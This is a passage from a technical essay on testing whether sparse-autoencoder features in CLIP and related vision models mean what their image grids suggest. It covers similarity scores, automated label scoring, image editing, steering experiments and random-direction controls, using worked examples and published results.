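To find out which score is more useful, Filus and Pokuciński trained a classifier on each SAE's activations, removed the features that mattered most for a class, and measured how much accuracy fell on that class. SAEs with higher average scores tended to lose more accuracy. When they removed four features, the correlation over the 18 SAEs for CLIP was 0.86 for TMS and 0.65 for MS. When they removed 16 or 32, neither correlation was significant. MS did slightly better than TMS for DINOv3, and for BLIP2 when they removed up to eight features.

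TMS has its own bias toward sparser SAEs, though, because any two images being compared share at least the feature being scored. If 10 features are active on each image, two images with nothing else in common still have a similarity of $1/19$, or about 0.05. With 64 active features, the similarity is $1/127$, or about 0.008. Sparser SAEs also tended to lose more accuracy when the researchers removed only a few features, so sparsity could explain part of the correlation between TMS and the accuracy losses.

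TMS also depends on the contexts in which a concept occurs. A feature for bird wings will score well because wings usually appear with beaks and feathers, but a feature that responds perfectly to handwriting might score badly because images of handwritten letters, blackboards and shop signs have little else in common. Filus and Pokuciński expect their score to suit natural images, where concepts tend to occur in consistent contexts.

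### Judging CLIP with CLIP

Using CLIP to score its own features creates another problem that subtracting a baseline can't solve. If CLIP doesn't distinguish two things well, one feature may respond to both, and their image vectors may also be similar. OpenAI's neuron for Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip is a possible example. CLIP might place photos containing those words close together because the spellings are similar, which would make the neuron score as more coherent than a person would judge it to be.

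DINOv2 wasn't trained on captions, so it may not give similar embeddings to a photo of a spider and an image of the word "spider". A feature that responds to both would then score low, even if CLIP does represent the concept. DreamSim isn't fully independent of CLIP, because some of its encoders had CLIP-style training.

The choice of comparison model may not matter much for ranking ordinary features. Pach and colleagues scored their 1,000 pairs with both DINOv2 and CLIP ViT-B, and people agreed with each version in about 81% of pairs. The most informative features to check by eye are those that score well with one model and badly with the other.

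Circular scoring is more of a concern when it decides a comparison between methods. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) trained a new version of CLIP whose output is already sparse, so it needs no SAE. Their main changes to the usual training were to expand the output to 55,296 dimensions and apply a ReLU to it. The model was about as accurate as an ordinary CLIP trained on the same data, averaging 75.6% on six image classification benchmarks, while the ordinary CLIP averaged 75.1%. A second, sparser version also averaged 75.1%.

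They then compared both versions with two existing CLIP SAEs, using OpenAI's original CLIP to calculate clarity on ImageNet. The last column applies the baseline correction to their figures:

| | Clarity | Corrected for baseline |
|---|---|---|
| All images (baseline) | 0.485 | 0 |
| First SAE | 0.519 | 0.07 |
| Second SAE | 0.521 | 0.07 |
| Sparse CLIP | 0.549 | 0.12 |
| Sparse CLIP, sparser version | 0.559 | 0.14 |

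After correction, the sparser version scores about twice as high as either SAE, but all the scores are low. One reason is that Qin and colleagues count every image that activates a feature above a tiny threshold, whereas Dreyer and colleagues count only the images that activate it most. Features that respond strongly to one thing and faintly to many others will therefore score poorly under Qin and colleagues' method.

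The comparison is probably biased towards Sparse CLIP. Its training pushes the output vectors of related images together, and the score measures closeness in the output of another model trained in the same way. The first SAE was trained on an earlier layer of a smaller CLIP model. Sparse CLIP's features are also active on fewer images, which tends to raise the score. Scoring with DINOv2 instead, and comparing against an SAE trained on the output of the matching ordinary CLIP, would make the result much more convincing.

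Even then, a good grid from Sparse CLIP wouldn't be evidence for a direction in ordinary CLIP. Qin and colleagues point out that what they learn about Sparse CLIP doesn't transfer directly to existing CLIP models.

### Scoring text labels

The scores so far don't evaluate the feature's label, which can be wrong even when the top images are very similar. The usual automatic check is CLIP similarity between the label and the top images, but this can favor labels that include irrelevant details. If a feature responds to dogs and its top images all show dogs on grass, "a dog on grass" will probably match the images better than "a dog".

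Meissen and colleagues instead give GPT-4.1 the label and up to 200 new images, half of which activate the feature, and ask which ones show the concept. *Precision* is the share of the images it picks that really activate the feature, and *recall* is the share of the activating images that it picks. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

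The non-activating images help detect labels that are too broad. Suppose a feature that responds only to dogs is labeled "an animal". GPT-4.1 will pick all 100 activating images, so recall is perfect. If 50 of the other images show cats and horses, it will pick those too, and precision falls to 0.67. Labels that are too narrow, such as "a dog on grass", lower recall if the test includes indoor dogs.

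To check the method, Meissen and colleagues applied it to directions for known attributes of synthetic faces. The correct labels scored 88.2%, and automatically written ones scored 85.2%. The correct labels didn't reach 100% because the directions were imperfect. So a low score may mean the label is wrong, the direction is not very selective, or GPT-4.1 can't recognise the concept.

They also found that labels improved when GPT-4.1 saw more examples. For satellite images, F1 rose from 63.4% with one example to 69.7% with 24, and most of the gain came from the first four. This suggests that very small grids, like SITH's three-image grids, can lead to worse labels.

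A balanced test, with equal numbers of activating and non-activating images, makes a label look more selective than it is. Suppose a feature is active on 100 of 100,000 images, and a label fits all 100 and 10% of the rest. In a test with 100 images of each kind, the label's precision would be 91%. Over the whole collection, it would fit 10,090 images, only 100 of which activate the feature, so its precision would be about 1%. For some features, random non-activating images are also too easy to rule out. If hardly any of them show animals, the test can't distinguish "a dog" from "an animal".

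Labels can also score high for reasons unrelated to their meaning. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), which examines evaluation data for language models, warns that structural shortcuts in the data could inflate scores. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with frozen random parts can come close to fully trained ones on this kind of test. A simple check for shortcuts is to score each feature with a label taken from a different feature. If the swapped labels do much better than chance, something other than their meaning is raising their scores, and the score for the correct label is too high by an unknown amount.

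## Testing a concept beyond its grid

If a direction stands for dogs, it should respond to dogs in photos nobody has looked at yet. Its score should drop when someone edits the dog out of a photo, and changing that score inside CLIP should change how well the photo matches captions about dogs. Testing these predictions in that order makes sense because each test takes more work than the one before and often corrects the label the next one relies on.

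### Predicting new images

The researcher first defines the concept precisely enough for a stranger to apply it. "Dogs", for example, leaves open whether wolves and cartoon dogs count. The researcher then chooses a threshold above which the direction counts as responding, and draws images from across the whole activation range of a collection that wasn't used to make the grid. Someone labels these images without seeing their activations. Here the activations predict the label, so precision and recall are swapped relative to the test by Meissen and colleagues. Precision is the share of images above the threshold that show the concept, and recall is the share of images showing the concept that are above the threshold.

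Suppose all nine of a feature's top images show dogs. In a new collection of 100,000 images, the feature is active on 500. These invented results come from labelling 50 images in each of three activation bands and 1,000 of the inactive images:

| Activation | Images in the collection | Images labelled | Dogs among them | Estimated dogs in the collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 8 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
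| 4 to 8 | 150 | 50 | 45 | 135 |
| Between 0 and 4 | 250 | 50 | 33 | 165 |
| 0 | 99,500 | 1,000 | 16 | 1,592 |

The feature is active on about 400 dogs, so its precision is 400/500, or 80%. But the collection contains about 1,992 dogs, so its recall is only 20%, even though the grid was accurate.

The missed dogs usually show what is wrong with the label. If they all face away from the camera, the feature may respond to dogs' faces. The SAE may also have divided dogs among several features. Either way, the narrower label needs testing on another set of images, because it was chosen to fit the first set.

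Most of the labelling effort goes into the inactive images. If the researcher had labelled only 50 of them, there would have been a 44% chance of finding no dogs, and recall would have looked perfect. Even with 1,000, the 95% interval for recall runs from about 13% to 30%. It is quicker to collect 200 dog photos from a source unrelated to the feature and count how many activate it, which gives a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. CLIP's text search is a poor source because it will mostly return the dogs that CLIP represents most clearly.

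A feature with low precision is not selective for the concept, and one with low recall does not cover the whole concept, although it may still be selective for a part. As a control, random directions should go through the same procedure, with thresholds set so that each also responds to 500 images. Each random direction also needs to be tested on a theme that someone has named from its own grid. Nobody chose the label "dogs" to fit the random directions, so testing them on it would make it too easy for the feature to do better.

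Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) tried an informal version of this in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, using an SAE feature that seemed to respond to Brazil. It was active on views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement of Copacabana, but not on Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. The negative results are the informative ones, because a feature for flags would have responded to the Argentine flag and a feature for South America would have responded to both.

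Stevens and colleagues also looked for a Brazil feature in DINOv2 and found one that was active on the Brazilian pictures, but its top ImageNet images were lamps. The SAE had 24,576 features, so it isn't surprising that one happened to fit a handful of pictures. The CLIP feature could also have matched by chance, but this is less likely because it passed the near-miss test too. They conclude that CLIP learns about countries from captions in a way that DINOv2 doesn't from images alone. Their examples fit that conclusion, but they don't report precision or recall, and a search through one SAE can't show that DINOv2 lacks the concept.

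### Editing images

When two things nearly always occur together, as dogs and lawns do in some collections, predicting a feature's scores can't show which one it responds to. Editing a photo to remove the dog or replace the lawn supplies the missing combinations. If the original photo scores 8, the empty lawn scores 1 and the dog on a carpet scores 7.5, the feature responds to the dog rather than the lawn.

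The claim that the direction represents dogs fails if the score stays high after the dog is removed, or falls just as much when only the lawn changes. Because editing software leaves traces, the control is an edit of similar size that leaves the dog and lawn unchanged, such as removing a bench. Applying the same edits to photos in the middle of the activation range also helps, because a second theme may appear there.

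Editing an image can show that a feature's label is too simple. Han and colleagues describe a CLIP feature for roaring faces that needs eyes and a nose as well as an open mouth. Covering only the eyes should therefore lower the feature's activation, even though someone looking at the grid might label it an open-mouth feature.

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, trained a linear classifier to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, from the image vectors of a CLIP model specialised in skin lesions. One of the SAE features that counted most towards "not melanoma" seemed to respond to a red hue in the background. When they added red to the test images, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. Both changes would be expected if redness pushes the classifier towards "not melanoma".

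A red tint changes many features at once, so this result alone doesn't show which direction was responsible. But Dreyer and colleagues retrained the classifier after adding random amounts of the red-hue direction to the image vectors, which made that direction useless as a clue. The same tint then lowered accuracy on melanomas by 5.1 points instead of 20.6, which is much better evidence that the direction mattered.

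Newly generated images can test stranger predictions. If the mixed lists of texts that Gandelsman and colleagues found for CLIP's neurons are right, a picture of a dog should be more likely to pass for a deer when it also contains things that share neurons with deer. To test this, they picked the 100 neurons that most affected CLIP's choice between two classes and collected the most important words from those neurons' lists. A language model worked the words into captions, and an image generator turned the captions into pictures. These are the numbers of pictures, out of 100, that fooled CLIP:

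| Object shown → class chosen | Words from 100 random neurons | Words closest to the difference between the classes | Words from the selected neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse → automobile | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| Dog → deer | 0.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 |
| Bird → frog | 0.3 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Ship → truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Ship → automobile | 1.3 | 1.3 | 7.0 |

Most success rates are low, but the selected neurons beat the random ones every time, so the lists do contain information about what confuses CLIP. The test pools 100 neurons, so it can't confirm the list for any single neuron.

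### Changing the activations

The first two tests concern what makes a direction respond. To find out whether CLIP uses the direction, someone has to change it and measure the output. Stevens and colleagues set out a procedure for SAE features:

1. Run an image through the model up to the SAE's layer, and encode each patch's activation vector $x$ to get the feature activations.
2. Decode them to get the reconstruction $\hat x$, and store the error $x-\hat x$.
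3. Change the chosen feature's activation from $f$ to $f'$, and decode again to get $\hat x'$.
4. Add the stored error back, and run the rest of the model on the result.
5. Compare the output with the original one.

This is equivalent to the method of Gu and colleagues, which adds a multiple of the feature's decoder direction $d$ to the original vector:

$$x' = (x-\hat x)+\hat x' = x+(f'-f)\,d,$$

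so the only change is a step of length $|f'-f|$ along $d$.

If the feature's activation is 6 and the researcher sets it to 0, each patch's vector moves by 6, so the control should also move each vector by 6, in a random direction. Erasing a random direction, meaning setting the image's score on it to zero, would be too small a change. In 768 dimensions, an activation vector of length 30 typically scores only about 1.1 on a random direction, so erasing that direction moves the vector less than a fifth as far. That comparison would favour the feature even if CLIP didn't use it.

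*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey that mainly covers language models, defines three measures that also work here. *Necessity* is the share of performance lost when the researcher removes a component. *Sufficiency* is the share that remains when the researcher removes everything else, and it will be close to zero for nearly any single feature. *Specificity* is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the total effect on the target and a set of other behaviours. Suppose that suppressing a "dog" feature lowers accuracy on dogs from 80% to 60%, and changes accuracy on cats, cars and birds by 2, 1 and 1 points. Its necessity is 20/80, or 0.25, and its specificity is 20/24, or 0.83. If a step of the same length in a random direction changes all four accuracies by 1 point, its specificity is 1/4, or 0.25.

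The researcher needs both numbers, because a feature that lowered accuracy on dogs by 0.01 points and affected nothing else would have perfect specificity. If the feature affects accuracy on dogs no more than random steps do, the experiment does not support the claim that CLIP uses it. If it affects everything equally, CLIP's output depends on the direction, but the label is wrong or incomplete. Barez and colleagues also recommend an interchange test, in which the researcher swaps the feature's activations between two images, such as a dog photo and a cat photo, and checks whether the output changes to match.

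Stevens and colleagues applied their procedure to a photo of a blue jay. The patches on the bird's wing activated a feature whose top images showed blue feathers. When they suppressed this feature, a classifier built on CLIP changed its prediction to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue plumage. In DINOv2, suppressing a "sand" feature changed the labels on the sandy parts of a scene to "earth, ground" and "water" and left the other labels almost unchanged.

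These are the results one would hope for, and the second is also a good test of specificity because the feature was suppressed in every patch. But they are individual examples found by exploring, and there is no comparison with a random step of the same length. It would be easy to repeat the first test on every blue jay in a dataset and count how many become nutcrackers.

### Steering generated images

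Some image generators take CLIP's image vectors as input, so they can show the effect of an intervention. In 2024, one project trained an SAE on the output of a very large CLIP model, using 1.4 million images from ImageNet. Of the SAE's features, which numbered about 163,000, 58,000 (35%) were active on at least one image. To visualise a feature, the project added it to a standard template at 7.5 times its highest activation in the data, then gave the result to the image generator Kandinsky 2.2.

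A reviewer judged these pictures for 200 randomly chosen features and found that 88% clearly showed the change. Google's Gemini model also labeled each feature from its top images and its generated picture. The reviewer rated 63% of 200 random labels as good or great, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 70%. The other 37% were rated lower, even though Gemini had evidence from an intervention (the generated picture) as well as from a grid.

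The project chose both samples at random but didn't test random directions. A generator trained to make sensible pictures may well turn a large step in a random direction into something a reviewer can recognise. The labels were also partly based on the generated pictures, so their agreement with those pictures isn't independent support.

The pictures are still useful for checking a label. In a follow-up with a second SAE, the demonstration's creator labeled some features "tiger." One reader pointed out that the generated cats were spotted or black but never striped, so the features must represent a leopard.

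In the second SAE, a single feature may also cover only a small part of a subject. Hundreds of features were often active per image, including several for the same subject, and the project grouped them to make them easier to control. Turning down the features for an animal shrank the animal until it disappeared. A grid for one of those features might look like a grid for the whole animal, even though the feature contributes only some of the detail.

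All of this shows how an image generator uses CLIP's vectors. Learning how CLIP computes them requires an intervention earlier in CLIP.

### Steering CLIP and removing its features

Joseph and colleagues did this with SAEs on ViT-B-32. They set one feature to a high value (150) on every patch, then compared CLIP's probabilities for a list of 5,000 words before and after. If $P_i(v)$ is the probability of word $v$ for image $i$, and $\tilde P_i(v)$ is the probability after steering, then the feature's steerability over a set of images $I$ is

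$$S_f=\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}\sum_{v}\big(\tilde P_i(v)-P_i(v)\big)^2.$$

A feature that moves all the probability to one previously unlikely word scores about 1. If it spreads the probability evenly over ten words, it scores $10\times 0.1^2=0.1$. Of the 12,000 features, 1,322 passed this threshold. About 100 features moved nearly all the probability to one word, such as "dragon". Others favoured a group of related words. One raised the probability of "sand", "desert" and "beach" without concentrating it on any one of them, perhaps because the list lacked the right word.

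Steerability measures how concentrated the effect is, not whether it matches the grid. Someone testing a label should therefore check whether the words that gain probability fit the label.

They also report that steering with features reached about 550 of the 5,000 words, while steering with neurons reached about 50. Both figures come from a quarter of the available directions in the same layer, which was about 12,000 features but only 192 neurons, so the neurons reached more words per direction. Steering with 12,000 random directions would have helped show how much of the SAE's advantage comes from having better directions and how much from having more of them.

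Their most practical experiment was a defence against misleading text, the weakness behind OpenAI's "trash" attack. They wrote misleading words on ImageNet photos, found the features that became more active, and added features with similar directions. That gave 495 features, or 1% of the dictionary. They then removed these features and measured accuracy on three sets of attacked images, comparing the result with Defense-Prefix, a method that adds a learned token before each class name:

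| | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| Features removed | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

Removing the features helped on all three and lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photos by only 0.7 points. This is good evidence that CLIP uses these features, as a group, when text causes it to make errors. It doesn't show that all 495 are needed, or that each one responds only to text.

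Joseph and colleagues did include random controls in two other experiments, where they removed features linked to a misleading clue. In one, the clue was hair colour in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos. CLIP often identifies gender less accurately when hair colour is misleading, and removing the "blond" features raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 77.78% to 81.11%. Removing random features left it at 77.78% in every layer, at least when the researchers required overall accuracy to hold up.

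I would not put much weight on that contrast. The group apparently contained 180 photos, since all its accuracies are multiples of 1/180, and the improvement was six photos in the best of many combinations of layer and SAE. The random control was also very weak. In one type of SAE, only 64 of 49,152 features are active on a patch, so removing 100 random features would not change a typical patch. A fair control would remove features that are about as active on the same photos.

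The Waterbirds results are stronger. Under a looser rule that let accuracy in other groups fall by up to 4 points, removing background features from one layer raised the worst group's accuracy from 22.4% to 36.6%, and overall accuracy rose slightly. A 14.2-point gain is unlikely to come from chance variation on a few photos, although the random control is still weak.

### When removing a feature does nothing

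Gandelsman and colleagues measured how much CLIP makes up for the loss of its neurons. Instead of removing a neuron and letting the rest of the model adjust, they calculated its *second-order effect*, which is what it contributes to the output through the later attention heads:

$$\phi_n(I)=\sum_{\ell,h}\sum_i \big(p_i(I)\,a_i^{\ell,h}(I)\big)\,\big(P\,W^{\ell,h}w_n\big)$$

Here $p_i(I)$ is neuron $n$'s activation on patch $i$ of image $I$, and $a_i^{\ell,h}(I)$ is the attention weight from the class token to that patch in head $h$ of a later layer $\ell$. The neuron writes the vector $w_n$, the head multiplies it by the matrix $W^{\ell,h}$, and $P$ maps the result into CLIP's shared space for images and captions. Only the first bracket depends on the image.

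"Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP" reports that CLIP still classified 52.3% of ImageNet images correctly when the activations of all the neurons in layer 9 of ViT-B-32 were replaced with their averages. When only the second-order effects were replaced with their averages, accuracy was 29.6%. The paper attributes the difference to the model compensating for the change in the first case. An ordinary removal test can therefore make a layer look much less important than it normally is. However, the second-order effect leaves out paths through later MLPs and any change in the attention patterns.

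These effects are significant for less than 2% of images per neuron, and averaging out the small effects on the remaining images barely changed accuracy. Measuring an intervention over a whole dataset may therefore miss such an effect. If removing a neuron lowers accuracy by 10 points on 2% of images and has no effect on the rest, overall accuracy falls by only 0.2 points. The test should focus on images where the neuron or feature is strongly active, and use the same images for the controls.

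Dreyer and colleagues estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to a particular match between an image and a caption. If $a_j$ is feature $j$'s activation and $y$ is the similarity between the image and the caption, the contribution is

$$R_j = y-y\big|_{a_j=0}\approx a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}.$$

The derivative is how much the similarity would rise for a small increase in the feature's activation. A feature with an activation of 5 and a derivative of 0.02 contributes about 0.10, while one with an activation of 8 and a derivative of 0.001 contributes only 0.008. The second feature might have the better grid even though CLIP hardly uses it for this caption.

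To check the estimates, they removed active features from the last layer of CLIP ViT-L/14 in order of estimated contribution and tracked the similarity as it fell. The area under the similarity curve was about 17, compared with about 25 when they removed active features in random order. This control is better than removing features at random from the whole dictionary, because every feature it removes is active. There is also little room for self-repair, because no transformer layers follow.

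To find mistakes, they then recorded how much each feature normally contributes on images of each ImageNet class, and searched for high-scoring images from outside the class where a feature's contribution was more than three standard deviations above its average. They found more than 220 problems. Some came from words with two meanings, such as "crane", and others from compound names such as "Egyptian cat", text in the image, or objects that often appear together. A grid might correctly identify a feature for construction cranes, but only a test like this would show that the feature also makes CLIP match a building site to the name of a bird.

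### Interpretable features and steerable features

A good grid might still be a useful clue that a feature affects the output. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, 2025) tested this on all 65,536 features of an SAE for a late layer of CLIP ViT-L/14.

They gave each feature a label from a list of 1,197 concepts by comparing its activations over many images with CLIP's similarity between those images and each concept. The feature's interpretability score was the strength of its best match. To measure steerability, they gave LLaVA a white image, set the feature to a high value and asked what the image showed, in one word. They then scored the similarity between that word and the label. One feature labelled "bathroom" made LLaVA answer "bathroom", but one labelled "toiletries" made it answer "strawberry".

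Kulkarni and colleagues counted a feature as interpretable or steerable if its score for that property was above average. They found that 18.8% of features were both, 19.9% were only interpretable, 25.0% were only steerable and 36.3% were neither.

The paper emphasises how few features are both. But if two unrelated scores each divided the features in half, only 25% would be high on both, so a figure of 19% isn't surprising. It is more informative to ask whether interpretable features are more likely to be steerable. Kulkarni and colleagues repeated the analysis with a threshold based on how well CLIP's own neurons steer LLaVA, with a DINOv2 version of LLaVA, and with UnCLIP, an image generator. The following percentages come from their counts:

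| Model steered | Interpretable features that are steerable | Other features that are steerable |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with CLIP | 49% | 41% |
| LLaVA with CLIP, threshold from neurons | 75% | 71% |
| LLaVA with DINOv2 | 46% | 42% |
| UnCLIP | 45% | 58% |

A feature's interpretability barely predicts how well it steers LLaVA, and more interpretable features tend to steer UnCLIP less well. A feature can steer LLaVA reliably and still score badly if the concept it steers towards isn't on the list of concepts. The UnCLIP score avoids this problem because it compares the generated picture with the feature's top images instead of the feature's label.

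Steerability also depends on which model is steered. Kulkarni and colleagues trained additional directions for chosen concepts, and for the 1,329 concepts available in both models, the correlation between steerability in LLaVA and in UnCLIP was only 0.06. The two use different CLIP models and layers, which probably partly explains the low correlation. Still, anyone who claims that a direction is "used" should specify which output it affects, because a direction that fails to steer LLaVA may affect another model's output.

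Features that are hard to name may matter more than their grids suggest. Kulkarni and colleagues removed features one at a time and found that removing one that was neither interpretable nor steerable harmed the SAE's reconstruction about 11 times as much as removing one that was only interpretable. Dreyer and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since the features that responded most strongly to their top images tended to have top images that looked more alike (a correlation of 0.75). Both results can be true because a feature may never respond strongly but still respond to so many images that the reconstruction depends on it. Such a feature would probably have a confusing grid.

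### What a successful intervention leaves open

An intervention shows what happens when someone moves CLIP's activations along a direction. It doesn't show that CLIP normally moves them that way itself.

If a researcher adds the text vector for "dog" to CLIP's final image vector, simple geometry guarantees that the image will match "dog" better, even if no image has ever produced that direction. Very large steps are also a problem, because holding a feature at 150 on every patch, or at 7.5 times its highest natural activation, gives the later layers inputs that no photo produces. Joseph and colleagues suggest this as one reason some features had scattered effects. Steps within the range found in real photos are more convincing, even if their effects are smaller.

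Even a step of natural size can mislead. Suppose a layer has three numbers, $(a,b,c)$. Both $a$ and $c$ are 2 for dog photos and 0 for other photos, while $b$ is 0 for every photo. The later layers calculate the "dog" output as $b+c$. Because $b$ never changes, CLIP uses only $c$ to recognise dogs.

Now take the direction $d=(0.71,0.71,0)$, which has nothing to do with $c$:

| Photo and intervention | Activation vector | Score on $d$ | "Dog" output |
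|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (2, 0, 2) | 1.4 | 2 |
| Empty lawn | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Dog, with its score on $d$ removed | (1, −1, 2) | 0 | 1 |
| Empty lawn, with the dog's score on $d$ | (1, 1, 0) | 1.4 | 1 |

The direction's grid would contain only dogs, with perfect precision and recall. Removing the direction halves the output for the dog, and giving the lawn the dog's score raises the lawn's output halfway to the dog's. The direction passes every test described so far, even though CLIP never uses it, because it combines two numbers. One tracks dogs but doesn't affect the output, and the other affects the output but is constant.

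We can tell this from the values of $b$, because no real photo has a $b$ of 1 or −1. In a real model, we can check for this by finding the dimensions in which activations hardly vary between photos, removing them from the direction, and repeating the intervention with the rest. In the example, only $a$ remains, and the effect disappears.
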